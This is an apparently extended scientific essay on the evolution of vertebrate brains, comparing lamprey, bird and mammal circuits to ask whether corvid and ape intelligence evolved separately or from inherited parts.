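### A pallium that receives and commands

Sten Grillner's group at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm found that the lamprey's pallium processes vision and touch and can trigger movement. Neuroanatomists used to think that the pallium of fish and amphibians dealt almost entirely with smell. *On the evolutionary origin of the vertebrate cortex* (Suryanarayana, 2019) describes how electrical stimulation of one part of the pallium made the animals move their eyes, mouth or body, or start swimming. Another part contains a map of the visual field, and an area between the two has separate places that respond to touch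 on the head and the body. The visual and touch signals arrive through the thalamus, as they do in mammals.

The lamprey pallium has three layers, and about 22 per cent of its neurons are inhibitory, roughly the same proportion as in mammals. Some of its excitatory neurons receive signals from the thalamus, some connect to the opposite half of the cerebrum, and some send commands to the brainstem. Suryanarayana and colleagues propose that the amniote ancestor had a three-layered cortex with the same kinds of neuron.

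If they are right, the three stations of Karten's circuit are older than the amniote split. However, they compared the mammalian neocortex, the reptile dorsal cortex and the bird hyperpallium, which embryologists already accept as related. This leaves open the disputed question of where the similar circuit in the DVR came from.

The genetic evidence is also less clear than the evidence from wiring. In *A lamprey neural cell type atlas illuminates the origins of the vertebrate brain*, Lamanna, Hervas-Sotomayor and colleagues (2023) measured gene activity in 159,381 cells from adult and larval sea lampreys. The excitatory neurons of the pallium expressed genes that mark receiving, integrating and output neurons in jawed vertebrates, but in different combinations. Gene activity also did not differ between the visual, touch, motor and smell areas. Lamanna and colleagues conclude that the lamprey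 pallium corresponds to the whole pallium of land vertebrates, and that its genetic divisions arose later, in the lineage leading to land vertebrates. If so, the "dorsal pallium" that Grillner's group describes in lampreys would be a functional area without a genetic boundary.

Findings in goldfish are another reason for caution. In *Sensory maps in the telencephalic pallium of goldfish*, Ocaña, Gómez and colleagues (2026) filmed the surface of the pallium while they stimulated the fish, using a dye whose glow changes with the voltage across neurons' membranes. When they touched six fish at different points from head to tail, the centre of activity moved steadily across one region, and its position had a correlation of 0.87 with the position of the touch. Responses to different sound frequencies and tastes were also arranged in an orderly way.

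Yet these signals reach the goldfish pallium mainly through the preglomerular complex, a structure found only in the largest group of bony fish. It develops partly from the midbrain, and its relation to the thalamus is unresolved. Ocaña and colleagues leave open whether goldfish inherited their maps and changed the route into them or evolved the maps separately. An orderly sensory map is therefore poor evidence of common ancestry unless the pathway into it also matches.

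It seems well established that the amniote ancestor had a pallium that received information from several senses through the thalamus and could influence movement directly. The pallium's internal circuit is inferred.

### Choosing an action

An animal could do many things at any moment, some of which exclude one another. *The evolutionary origin of the vertebrate basal ganglia and its role in action selection* (Grillner, Robertson and Stephenson-Jones, 2013) explains how the basal ganglia help to determine which it does.

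At rest, the output neurons of the basal ganglia fire continuously and inhibit the brainstem centres that control swimming, turning, eye movements and feeding. This keeps those movements from starting by accident. To start a movement, the pallium and thalamus excite inhibitory neurons in the striatum, the input region of the basal ganglia. These silence the output neurons that were holding back that movement. Other striatal neurons suppress movements through a longer route that strengthens the output neurons' inhibition of the brainstem centres.

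Dopamine shifts the balance between the two routes by making the neurons that release movements easier to excite and those that suppress movements harder. Too little dopamine makes it difficult to start a movement, as in Parkinson's disease. *The Dopaminergic Control of Movement* describes the same problem in lampreys treated with MPTP, a poison that depletes dopamine. The animals moved little, became rigid and reacted slowly.

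Lampreys and mammals also share details that function alone would hardly dictate. Striatal neurons in both have the same two main types of dopamine receptor, divided between the two routes in the same way. In both, repeated signals from the pallium produce growing responses in the striatum, while repeated signals from the thalamus produce shrinking ones. It is hard to believe that two lineages independently arrived at this set of receptors and synapses, even if each could have evolved a brake and a way to release it. The case for inheritance is therefore about as good as comparative neuroscience offers.

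Researchers disagree about where the lamprey's striatum is. Lamanna and colleagues report that the region anatomists have traditionally called the striatum has the gene activity of part of the amygdala, and they find striatal-type neurons in a neighbouring region instead. Lampreys have a striatum either way, but physiologists may have to recheck which tissue some of their recordings came from.

The later changes matter for intelligence too. *Circuits regulating pleasure and happiness* points out that the lamprey's basal ganglia send their output mainly to the brainstem, while those of mammals send it mainly through the thalamus to the cortex. Through that loop, the basal ganglia can influence the cortex's next activity as well as movement. The older route still supports a good deal of behavior without the loop. Cats without a neocortex, but with the rest of the forebrain intact, search for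 food and eat it.

Grillner and colleagues suggest that the basal ganglia evolved mainly by adding copies of an existing module. In their account, each type of movement has its own module, which holds the movement back or releases it. Lineages with more varied behaviour added more modules, so primates would have many and lampreys few. This fits the similarity of the basal ganglia's parts across species, but it is a conceptual scheme, and nobody has counted the modules in lampreys or primates.

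### Learning from reward

Dopamine also affects which actions an animal will choose in future. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired a burst when the monkey received juice it did not expect. Once the monkey had learned that a light or sound predicted the juice, the burst came at the signal, and if the juice then failed to arrive, the neurons briefly fell quiet. They seemed to report the difference between the reward the animal got and the reward it expected. In the simplest version of this idea,

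prediction error = reward received − reward expected

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × prediction error

With a reward of 1, an initial expectation of 0 and a learning rate of 0.2, the first reward produces an error of 1 and raises the expectation to 0.2. The second produces an error of 0.8 and raises it to 0.36. As the expectation approaches 1, the error shrinks towards zero and learning stops. A missing reward would now produce an error close to −1 and lower the expectation again. In fuller versions of the model, a signal that predicts reward also produces a positive error, which accounts for the burst at the light.

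Much of the wiring for such a system is very old. The lateral habenula, a small region next to the thalamus, controls the dopamine neurons in every vertebrate investigated, from lampreys to primates (Stephenson-Jones, Kardamakis and colleagues, 2013, *Independent circuits in the basal ganglia for the evaluation and selection of actions*). Part of the basal ganglia excites the habenula, which mainly inhibits the dopamine neurons. The striatum can inhibit that part of the basal ganglia, which quiets the habenula and lets dopamine activity rise. The circuit can therefore lower dopamine after a bad outcome and raise it after a good one.

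The better evidence that early amniotes learned from prediction errors is that dopamine neurons signal these errors in both birds and mammals, since a lamprey's wiring does not show what its dopamine neurons compute. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and their colleagues played a distorting sound over chosen syllables while zebra finches sang. Dopamine neurons fired less after a distorted syllable, and more when the researchers left a frequently distorted syllable undistorted. The finches received no food or juice, so the neurons were apparently signaling the difference between how the song sounded and how the bird expected it to sound.

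Inheritance explains this shared way of using dopamine more simply than separate evolution on top of the old wiring, because the same neurons supply the same part of the brain in birds, mammals and other vertebrates. So an early amniote could probably learn by trial and error which actions brought rewards. This does not settle how far dopamine reaches into the parts of the bird pallium used for planning.

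### Remembering places

The mammalian hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. In 2021 Hannah Payne, Galen Lynch and Dmitriy Aronov reported similar cells in the hippocampus of the tufted titmouse, a small bird that hides food and finds it again. Excitatory neurons in chickens and mice also match best in the hippocampus.

Jiménez and colleagues found the corresponding region, the medial cortex, in both turtles and geckos. In goldfish, part of the outer pallium helps with learning and remembering places. Ocaña and colleagues say it is widely accepted as the match for the hippocampus, based on its development, gene activity and function. The mammalian hippocampus grows from the inner edge of the pallium. In these fish that edge ends up on the outside, because the walls of the embryonic forebrain fold outwards instead of inwards.

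The evidence for a shared hippocampal region does not seem to extend to lampreys. Anatomists used to call one lamprey brain region the medial pallium, but its excitatory neurons lack the typical pallial gene activity, and Lamanna and colleagues assign it to a part of the brain beside the thalamus. This matters little for comparing crows and apes, because the match between fish and land vertebrates already dates a hippocampal region to before the bird and mammal lineages split.

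### The inhibitory neurons

Most of the pallium's inhibitory neurons migrate into it from two zones of the embryonic subpallium. Lamanna and colleagues identified lamprey neurons expressing genes characteristic of each zone, and found both kinds in the pallium as well as below it. So the two sources, and very probably the migration, existed before jawed and jawless vertebrates split. This evidence and the close matches between chicken and mouse inhibitory neurons make these neurons the best-supported part of the cellular inheritance.

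Not every neuron type matches between lampreys and amniotes. In amniotes, a small protein called vasoactive intestinal peptide marks one group of inhibitory neurons in the cortex. Lampreys have it in the pallium too, but only in excitatory neurons. The broad families of neurons are ancient, but their details changed in later lineages.

### Vocal learning in songbirds and humans

None of these inherited parts is complex cognition, but two lineages can evolve something new from them. Vocal learning, the ability to copy sounds, is an example.

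A young male zebra finch listens to an adult, babbles, and over about two months shapes its babbling into a copy of the adult's song. Human infants learn to speak in a broadly similar way. Parrots and hummingbirds also learn their calls, as do some bats, whales, seals and elephants. Chickens, doves and most other birds do not, and monkeys and apes learn theirs very little, if at all. Songbirds and humans almost certainly evolved the ability separately, because so many non-learners lie between them on the family tree.

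Songbirds have specialised brain areas for vocal learning. In *Convergent transcriptional specializations in the brains of humans and song-learning birds* (2014), Andreas Pfenning, Erich Jarvis and their colleagues tested whether these areas have genetic counterparts in the human brain. They measured gene activity in vocal learners, including zebra finches and humans, and in doves, quails and macaques, which are not vocal learners.

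Comparing finch and human brains directly would mostly have shown what all forebrains share. The researchers therefore looked for specialised gene activity, where a gene is more or less active in a vocal area than in the tissue around it. They then searched the human brain for regions with the same specialisations and checked whether species that don't learn their vocalisations had them too.

The best matches were between areas with corresponding functions. The robust nucleus of the arcopallium (RA), which controls a songbird's vocal organ, matched the part of the human motor cortex that controls the larynx. Area X, a part of the songbird's striatum needed for learning song, matched a part of the human striatum active in speech. The activity of just over 50 genes had shifted in the same direction in both species, and most of these genes help control movement or form connections. One of them,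 *SLIT1*, helps steer growing nerve fibres and is less active in the vocal motor areas of learners. This may help neurons there connect directly to the neurons that drive the vocal muscles, a connection that is weak or absent in non-learners.

In a 2022 preprint, Gregory Gedman, Jarvis and colleagues used newer sequencing to extend the comparison. They reported about 350 genes with matching specialisations and related them to particular kinds of neuron.

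| Songbird area | Role in song | Human counterpart by gene activity |
|---|---|---|
| HVC, in the nidopallium | Times the sequence of sounds | Neurons of layers 2 and 3 in the laryngeal cortex |
| RA, in the arcopallium | Sends commands towards the vocal muscles | Output neurons of layer 5 in the laryngeal cortex |
| Area X, in the striatum | Learning from errors | Part of the striatum active in speech |
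| LMAN, in the nidopallium | Varies the song so that the bird can try alternatives | No close match |

These studies measured gene activity in adults, long after learning had begun, so some of the differences may result from using these areas rather than help build them. Neurons that drive fast, precise muscles may also need certain genes whatever their evolutionary history. A shared change in gene activity does not show that the same enhancers changed in both lineages.

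Matching genes also do not guarantee that neurons represent sounds in the same way. Zetian Yang and Michael Long reported in 2025 that neurons in the budgerigar's vocal motor area form an orderly map of the sounds the bird makes, similar to the one in the human speech cortex, with different neurons favouring different pitches. They did not find this arrangement in the zebra finch, the species in which Pfenning and colleagues had found the genetic match.

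### FoxP2

The best-known gene in vocal learning is *FoxP2*, which encodes a transcription factor. In 2001 Cecilia Lai, Simon Fisher and their colleagues traced a British family's speech disorder to it. About half the family's members over three generations had one faulty copy and great difficulty coordinating the movements of speech. In 2007 Sebastian Haesler, Constance Scharff and their colleagues reduced the gene's activity in Area X of young zebra finches, and the birds copied their tutors' songs incompletely and inaccurately.

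*FoxP2* had a role in the striatum long before speech or song evolved. It is among the genes that mark the striatum's projection neurons across the vertebrates that He and colleagues compared, most of which learn no vocalisations. Mice with the KE family's mutation are slow to learn new movements. The gene seems to support a general system for learning movements, which songbirds and humans each came to use for the voice. Similarly, squid and vertebrates both inherited *Pax6* long before either had a camera eye.

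Vocal learning counts as deep homology because the common ancestor of songbirds and humans had no song areas or speech cortex, but did have a pallium that commanded movement, a striatum in which *FoxP2* was active, and dopamine neurons that could probably signal errors. In 2008 Gesa Feenders, Jarvis and colleagues found that the vocal areas of songbirds, parrots and hummingbirds lie next to areas active when the birds move their bodies. They proposed that the vocal pathways evolved from this older motor pathway. This resembles Grillner's idea that new behaviour comes from adding modules of an old design.

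The common ancestor had the genes involved in the 50 or so matching shifts in gene activity, but it probably lacked the shifts themselves, since doves, quails and macaques lack them. The shifts arose separately in each lineage. Pfenning and colleagues call the result convergent, which fits the broad use of the word for any separate origin. Much of it is parallel evolution in its mechanism, because the same genes changed in corresponding parts of a system that both lineages inherited.

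Evidence about vocal learning does not automatically extend to reasoning or planning. Chimpanzees solve problems well but are poor vocal learners, so problem-solving does not require strong vocal learning. The two may still be connected in songbirds. In a 2023 study, Jean-Nicolas Audet, Mélanie Couture and Jarvis tested 23 bird species and found that those with more complex vocal learning were also better at solving problems and had relatively larger brains. This correlation across species could arise because large brains help with both abilities.

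Vocal learning is also unusually easy to study in this way because the muscles involved are known, so researchers can trace the neurons that control them and compare those neurons with their neighbours. An equivalent test for planning would have to compare the nidopallium caudolaterale and the prefrontal cortex with the tissue around each, and then with the same regions in related species that plan poorly. The vocal result makes a similar finding for planning more plausible but does not establish it.

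### Why most lineages stayed small-brained

Together, the inherited parts form a working system that lets an animal take in a scene, pick an action, learn whether it was rewarded and remember where it happened. On this evidence, birds and mammals separately enlarged that system and reorganised its pallium. Kristina Kverková, Pavel Němec and their colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, found that reptiles other than birds have on average less than a twentieth as many neurons as birds and mammals of similar body size. The biggest increases came separately, with the origins of birds and of mammals. If both lineages scaled up one inherited learning system, their similar abilities are much less surprising than if they had started from unrelated systems.

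Birds and mammals may even have separately evolved intermediate progenitors, cells that help enlarge the brain by multiplying neurons in mice and probably in older chick embryos. Jiménez and colleagues looked for these cells in developing turtles, using a gene that marks them in mammals, and detected none. Either birds and mammals evolved them independently, or turtles lost them.

Inheritance alone doesn't explain the intelligence of crows and apes, because lizards, turtles and crocodilians inherited the same system from the same ancestor. Salamanders and lampreys have older versions of much of it. Lampreys have had their basal ganglia for over 500 million years and still have what Grillner and colleagues call a "very limited behavioural repertoire". In terms of Powell's test, complex cognition is improbable given the inherited machinery alone. Something else must have made extra neurons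 worth having in two lineages and not in the others.

Birds and mammals both evolved a larger pallium that works with the basal ganglia and learns through dopamine. Lizards and lampreys have the same basic machinery but did not evolve the intelligence of a crow or an ape, so inheriting it was not sufficient. The case for parallel evolution doesn't depend on inheritance being sufficient. As with the sticklebacks' lost spines, selection may explain why the change happened and inheritance why it took a similar form. Comparing vertebrates can't establish whether the machinery was necessary, because every vertebrate inherited at least part of it.

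## Whether corvid and ape cognition evolved separately

An ability that crows and apes share could have one of three histories. Their common ancestor may have had it, and both lines kept it. The ancestor may have had a simpler form, which each line developed further. Or the ancestor may have lacked even a simpler form, and each line evolved the ability separately, perhaps from the same inherited neurons and genes. Each history should produce a different distribution of the ability among living animals.

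| History | Expected distribution |
|---|---|
| Inherited | Most mammals, birds and other reptiles have the ability, and the exceptions look like scattered losses |
| Enlarged in parallel | Nearly all of them have a simple form, and a few widely separated groups have a strong one |
| Newly evolved in each line | A few widely separated groups have the ability, and their relatives lack even a simple form |

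These predictions are hard to check, because an animal that fails a test may lack the ability, or it may be frightened, uninterested or unable to follow what the experimenter is doing. The answer also depends on how broadly researchers define the ability. Nearly all vertebrates can remember places, while planning for the next day's meal is at best rare. Hardly anyone has tested the animals whose results would be most informative, such as crocodilians, lizards and the platypus.

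### Following another animal's gaze

Gaze following comes closest to having the right spread of species. In its simple form, an animal looks in the same direction as another. In its harder form, a barrier hides what the other animal is looking at, and the observer moves to where it can see behind the barrier. This requires the observer to treat the other's gaze as directed at something the observer cannot yet see. Human infants manage the simple form at three to six months and the harder one only at about 18 months.

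Zeiträg, Reber and Osvath (2023), in *Gaze following in Archosauria*, tested both forms of gaze following in 30 animals, six each of American alligators, emus, greater rheas, elegant crested tinamous and red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens. Emus, rheas and tinamous are palaeognaths, which split from all other living birds about 110 million years ago and whose brains have changed relatively little since. Crocodilians are the closest living relatives of birds, so if alligators and all four birds share a behaviour, their common ancestor probably had it too. A behaviour found only in the four birds probably appeared later, but before the last common ancestor of living birds.

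Two animals of the same species faced each other through a mesh. The researchers drew one animal's gaze upwards, sideways or behind a barrier, using a laser dot, food or, for alligators, a blue ball that the second animal could not see. In some trials they showed the first animal nothing, and in others they left it out, to make sure the second animal was reacting to a gaze and not to the dot or ball.

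All five species followed gaze into the distance, the birds in 63 to 72 per cent of trials and the alligators in 24 per cent. Only the birds looked behind the barrier. The birds also sometimes "checked back", meaning that after following the other bird's gaze, they turned to look at that bird again, as if to find out what they had missed. Researchers had previously reported this behaviour only in humans, apes and Old World monkeys.

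Every amniote species that researchers have tested follows gaze into the distance, so crows and apes probably inherited that ability. Zeiträg and colleagues think a harder form of gaze following, which requires basic perspective taking, arose in early birds or in the dinosaurs from which they descend. In mammals, researchers have found this form only in monkeys, apes, wolves and dogs. Those groups appeared some 60 million years after the latest likely date for its origin in the dinosaur line. If that is right, ravens inherited the ability from ancestors they share with chickens, and it is not a sign of special corvid intelligence. It also did not bring a full set of social habits with it, since *The selfish preen* reports that palaeognaths do not preen one another, though many other birds do.

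This comparison includes few reptiles. Before the alligators, the bearded dragon was the only reptile that had taken the barrier test, and it also failed. *Cold-blooded culture?* describes more recent evidence that red-footed tortoises do look behind the barrier. If that result holds, either tortoises evolved the skill separately, or the skill is older than birds and the alligators lost it or did not show it in the test.

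There is some reason to suspect that the alligators didn't show the harder skill, which the barrier test measures. When a companion looked up, they looked behind themselves, which Zeiträg and colleagues say could be an early form of that skill. One bird, the northern bald ibis, has also failed the barrier test, and the review *Gaze following* suggests that a flaw in the experiment may explain the failure. That may well be so, but discounting the ibis's failure would also call for caution about the alligators'.

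Ravens can also take account of a rival they cannot see, which is more demanding than the barrier skill. In 2016 Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner taught ravens to look through a peephole into the next room. The ravens later hid food while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven from that room. They hid it hastily when the peephole was open, as they did when a rival was visibly watching, but took their time when it was closed. No rival was present, so the ravens could not have been reacting to the direction of its head. Experimenters have not tried anything comparable with emus or alligators, so the evolutionary history of this ability is much less certain than that of the barrier skill.

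### Ravens and apes on the same tests

Pika and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison between a corvid and apes, adapting a set of tests that other researchers had used with children, chimpanzees and orangutans. They gave eight hand-raised ravens nine tasks about objects and six about social cues, and repeated them when the birds were 4, 8, 12 and 16 months old. In a typical task, an experimenter hid food under one of three cups, moved the cups around and let the raven peck at one.

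The ravens did best at comparing quantities and worst at keeping track of locations, where both apes clearly beat them. They scored slightly below the apes on tasks about causes and communication. They did about as well as the apes on the "theory of mind" tasks, which consisted of looking up when a human looked up and choosing the cup a human was trying to reach. Pika and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks may test only precursors to understanding other minds.

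How much ravens and apes differed across types of task is also less certain than it first appears. The researchers call this effect significant, but its *p*-value is 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With eight ravens, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

The larger difficulty is that the tests do not separate apes from other primates very well. Long-tailed macaques and olive baboons scored much like the apes, and chimpanzees did better than macaques only in tasks about space and tools. So matching an ape on most of these tasks does not require abilities that distinguish apes from other primates. The ravens did best at comparing quantities, which is among the least distinctive of the abilities tested, since pigeons and even guppies can tell a larger number of items from a smaller one.

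Low scores are also hard to interpret. Four parrot species scored at about chance on the tests, though parrots solve difficult problems in other experiments. The two people who tested the ravens had raised them by hand, whereas the parrots worked with ten familiar experimenters and four unfamiliar assistants. The ravens did poorly at following hidden food, although other researchers have found ravens very good at it. Pika and colleagues suggest that these ravens may have seen the experimenter as a rival for the food.

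Object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden objects, offers a better comparison because many laboratories have measured it on the same six-stage scale. At stage four, an animal can find an object that it saw someone cover completely. It may still make the "A-not-B error", searching in the old hiding place after watching someone hide the object in a new one. At stage six, it can find an object that someone moved while it was hidden in a container.

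Miller, Claisse and colleagues (2026), in *Development of cognition in corvids*, report that many kinds of animal reach the fourth stage, while great apes, parrots and corvids have shown they can reach the sixth. This is roughly what we would expect if separate lineages enlarged an inherited ability. The evidence would be more convincing if researchers had tested more of the species in between.

Miller and colleagues reviewed 47 studies of young corvids published between 2005 and 2025. Of the 33 that identified how performance changed with age, 20 found improvement, four found decline, five found stability and four found no pattern. The ravens tested by Pika and colleagues did not improve between 4 and 16 months, perhaps because most of their development was already over. Carrion crows and ravens reach the sixth stage of object permanence at about 13 or 14 weeks.

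Crows and human children pass through these stages in much the same order, but abilities that evolved separately would probably develop in that order too, because an animal that cannot follow a visible move could hardly follow a hidden one. The shared order is therefore weak evidence of a common inheritance. A comparison with the young of less accomplished birds would be more useful, but only seven of the 47 studies tested more than one species. Of the 47, 21 came from Austria.

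### Do ravens plan?

In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens plan for the future as flexibly as apes do. They taught five ravens to open a box of food with a stone tool. Later, with the box out of sight, they offered each bird a tray holding the tool and several useless objects, and brought the box back 15 minutes afterwards. They ran a similar test with a token that the birds could exchange for food. The ravens chose and used the correct object in at least about 80% of trials, even when they had to wait 17 hours. They also tended to choose the tool over a small piece of food they could eat immediately.

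Ravens do not use tools in the wild, so an instinct for toolmaking cannot easily explain the result. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that planning evolved independently in corvids and apes.

Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf objected that the ravens did not need to think about the future. During training, only the tool and the token had led to food, so the birds might simply have picked the objects they had learned to value. In 2018 Johan Lind simulated animals that learn only by association and showed that this explanation could work. In the simulation, an object that leads to food becomes valuable in itself, and can become more valuable than a small piece of food. The simulated animals made much the same choices as the ravens.

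Lind's model closely resembles the dopamine-based learning that early amniotes probably passed on to both birds and mammals. So if the critics are right, the ravens' performance is evidence of an inherited ability, and it is much less surprising that they match apes. Lind's simulations also reproduced results from apes, so the ape experiments are open to the same objection.

Other experiments are harder to explain this way. Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and their colleagues reported in 2007 that western scrub-jays store food for the next morning. The jays had learned that they would get breakfast if they woke in one room but not in another. When the researchers unexpectedly gave them nuts in the evening, the jays hid more in the room without breakfast, although hiding food there had never brought them a reward.

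In 2020 Markus Boeckle and colleagues showed New Caledonian crows one of two baited devices, let them choose among five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the device ten minutes after that. The crows picked the tool that suited the device they had seen rather than tools that had worked on other occasions. Critics replied that the test had the same problems as earlier ones, which Boeckle's group disputed. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) cite the exchange as an example of a debate that experiments have not resolved.

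Even if corvids and apes both plan, their planning may have evolved from an older ability. Pendleton and Clayton describe how, just before a rat sets off towards a goal, its place cells can fire in a sequence that traces a possible route. If birds' place cells also trace routes before a choice, both lineages may have extended an inherited ability to look a short distance ahead.

### Neuron numbers

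A corvid's brain is small but contains a great many neurons. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz, Pavel Němec and their colleagues estimated the number by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension, counting the cell nuclei in small samples and scaling up. *Bird brains* summarises their finding that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, and a larger share of them in the forebrain. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, while a rhesus macaque, whose brain is six times as heavy, has about 1.7 billion in its cortex.

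A chimpanzee has several times as many neurons as either, so neuron numbers do not explain why ravens would equal chimpanzees, though they help to explain how a small brain can do so much. They also do not predict every result. In 2018 great tits, whose brains are about 3 per cent of the size of a raven's, took food correctly from the transparent tube in 80 per cent of trials, close to the scores of corvids and apes.

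Kverková, Němec and their colleagues identified only four major changes in how neuron numbers relate to brain size during more than 300 million years of amniote evolution. Two were separate increases at the origins of birds and of mammals. The other two came in the ancestors of monkeys and apes and in those of a large group of land birds that includes songbirds, parrots, owls and hawks. The lineages leading to crows and to apes therefore each went through two successive increases that the other did not share.

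The cerebellum also grew. An emu has 15.75 times as many neurons in its cerebrum as a Nile crocodile, and 20.5 times as many in its cerebellum. Zeiträg and colleagues suggest that a large cerebellum helps birds to predict what other animals will do, and so to look behind barriers. Barton and Barrett point out that the cerebellum expanded rapidly relative to the neocortex in apes. Birds and mammals undisputedly inherited the cerebellum from a common ancestor, so it is a clear case of parallel enlargement, but its role in perspective taking is still a hypothesis.

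### The nidopallium caudolaterale and the prefrontal cortex

In 1982 Jesper Mogensen and Ivan Divac damaged the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), the bird's functional counterpart of the prefrontal cortex, in pigeons trained to alternate between two choices with a pause in between. The birds became much worse at the task, as mammals do after damage to the prefrontal cortex. Both regions receive information from several senses, influence movement and have a dense supply of dopamine. Maldarelli and Güntürkün describe both as hubs, strongly connected to many regions that are more specialised.

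Neurons in the two regions also behave alike. In 2014 Lena Veit, Konstantin Hartmann and Andreas Nieder showed crows a picture, removed it, and after a delay had them pick it out from others. Many NCL neurons kept firing during the delay, and their activity depended on which picture the crow was remembering. In another experiment, crows reported whether they had seen a very faint stimulus. The activity of some NCL neurons matched the crow's report, even when the report was wrong.

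However, the prefrontal cortex is at the front of the mammalian pallium, while the NCL is at the back of the bird's. In Puelles's scheme, they also grow from different divisions of the embryonic pallium, the prefrontal cortex from the dorsal and the NCL from the ventral. They are therefore unlikely to have evolved from a single planning region in the common ancestor. Güntürkün (2016) likewise concluded that birds and mammals developed these arrangements independently.

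The NCL is nevertheless much older than crows. Pigeons, chickens and zebra finches have one too, so it probably existed before the end of the age of dinosaurs. As with perspective taking, corvids seem to have inherited the basic form from early birds and elaborated it. Maldarelli and Güntürkün also mention the possibility that the forerunner of the hippocampus was the main hub in early vertebrates and that other regions later took over this role in birds and in mammals. The hub's function would then be older than the regions that now perform it.

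### Four features that may be hard to replace

*Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) proposes that complex cognition may depend on four features of the brain. It argues that birds and mammals evolved all four convergently, which suggests that complex cognition is hard to achieve without them. Each feature combines inherited and newly evolved elements in different proportions.

The first is a large number of associative neurons in the pallium. These neurons combine information instead of receiving it directly from the senses or sending out commands. Their large numbers evolved separately in each line. Many of the inhibitory neurons among them belong to types inherited from a common ancestor, but the ancestry of most of the excitatory ones is disputed.

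A region like the prefrontal cortex is the strongest candidate for a trait that evolved separately, because the NCL in birds and the prefrontal cortex in mammals differ in position, structure and embryonic source. The dense supply of dopamine to associative areas looks mostly like reuse. Both lineages inherited the dopamine neurons, and each seems to have extended or strengthened their connections to the regions it was enlarging.

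The last feature is the pattern of firing that keeps information in working memory. A group of neurons can keep firing after a stimulus ends if its members excite one another strongly enough, while inhibitory neurons stop the activity from spreading. Birds and mammals inherited neurons that could form such groups. Fruit flies also use such a group to keep track of their heading in the dark, so this kind of firing may also be fairly easy to evolve. Finding it in both crows and monkeys is therefore weak evidence for either account.

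So only one of the four is a good candidate for a wholly separate origin. The others look more like inherited parts that were separately enlarged or rearranged, so their recurrence in two related lineages is less surprising.

### Was it intelligence that converged?

Barton and Barrett question whether there is a single trait to explain. Many researchers say corvids and apes separately evolved general intelligence, a capacity that improves performance on many kinds of problems. Barton and Barrett accept that the animals' behaviour has converged, but argue that this does not show that the same mental process produces it. In their view, an animal thinks with its particular body and senses, and researchers are wrong to treat hands, beaks and eyes as nuisances to control for.

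Some of Barton and Barrett's examples come from tests that are supposed to measure thought alone. Babies who make the A-not-B error can pass the test if an experimenter puts weights on their arms or stands them up. Three species of primate reacted differently to a magician's sleight of hand depending on how opposable their thumbs were. In a study that Barton and Barrett cite, New Caledonian crows that had practised following a human's hand movements were more likely to pass the A-not-B test than crows that had practised something else, so poor scores may have little to do with self-control.

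One good reply from comparative psychologists is to study how animals fail. Two animals that solve a task in different ways can get the same score, but they are less likely to make the same pattern of mistakes. Pika and colleagues recommend a similar proposal, which also includes testing each ability with several tasks.

Working memory provides the best example so far. In 2021 Lukas Hahn, Jonas Rose and their colleagues gave crows a task designed for monkeys, in which the animal sees several coloured squares and must later notice which one has changed. Adding squares made the activity of NCL neurons less informative about each one, almost exactly as in the monkey prefrontal cortex. A calculation called divisive normalisation accounts for the results in both:

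response to one item = input from that item ÷ (constant + total input from all items)

If each item supplies an input of 10 and the constant is 1, the response with one item is 10/11, or 0.91. With two items it falls to 10/21, or 0.48, and with four to 10/41, or 0.24. Each added item weakens the memory of the others, until the animal can no longer tell which item has changed.

Crows and monkeys have very different eyes, limbs and ways of responding, so this result counts against the view that cognitive processes are always tied to a particular body. It does not show that crows and monkeys share a general intelligence, because it concerns only one component. It is also weak evidence about ancestry, because neurons in the fruit fly's smell system perform a similar calculation. Barton and Barrett's more modest claim therefore stands. Corvids and apes share a number of abilities, and nobody has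 shown that one general capacity produces them. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* acknowledges that no equivalent of an intelligence test works across species.

### A verdict for each ability

The answer differs from one ability to another. Toolmaking is the clearest case of separate evolution, because most birds and mammals do not make tools and even most crows do not use them regularly in the wild. However, the underlying capacity may be more widespread than the habit. Miller and colleagues note that rooks, which do not use tools in the wild, can use and modify them in captivity.

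| Ability | Most likely history | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Following gaze into the distance | Inherited from the common ancestor | Fairly high |
| Comparing quantities | Simple form inherited, perhaps enlarged in each line | Moderate |
| Finding hidden objects | Simple form inherited, strong form enlarged in parallel | Moderate |
| Working memory | Enlarged in parallel, with a new control region in each line | Moderate |
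| Holding back a direct reach for food | Enlarged in parallel from inherited control of movement | Moderate to low |
| Looking behind a barrier to see what another sees | Separate in birds and mammals, but much older than corvids | Moderate to low |
| Allowing for an unseen watcher | Separate, if apes do the same thing | Low |
| Planning for a future need | Separate in its strong form, if both groups have it | Low |
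| Making tools | Newly evolved in each line | High |

Confidence is lowest for the abilities people most often mean when they call crows and apes intelligent. Part of the uncertainty about planning is whether these animals do it at all. More tests on corvids and apes could settle that, but only tests on relatives less known for intelligence can show how much of the ability is new. If pigeons, lizards and opossums also anticipated future needs in some simple way, planning would belong with the abilities that birds and mammals enlarged in parallel rather than with those that probably evolved separately.

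## How much evidence two related lineages provide

Crows and apes probably inherited simple forms of several abilities and developed them further separately. Anyone who counts these as two origins of intelligence has to decide how much evidence they provide, given that both began with the same ancestral forebrain. Biologists face a similar problem whenever they compare species statistically.

### Why species are not independent data points

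Suppose a biologist plots brain size against body size for eight species and fits a straight line. A line can always pass through two points, so if the species are independent, six remain to test whether the relationship is real. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, pointed out that this count is right only if all eight species split from one ancestor at the same time and then evolved separately. If they are four pairs of close relatives, the biologist has little more than four independent points, and about two remain for the test.

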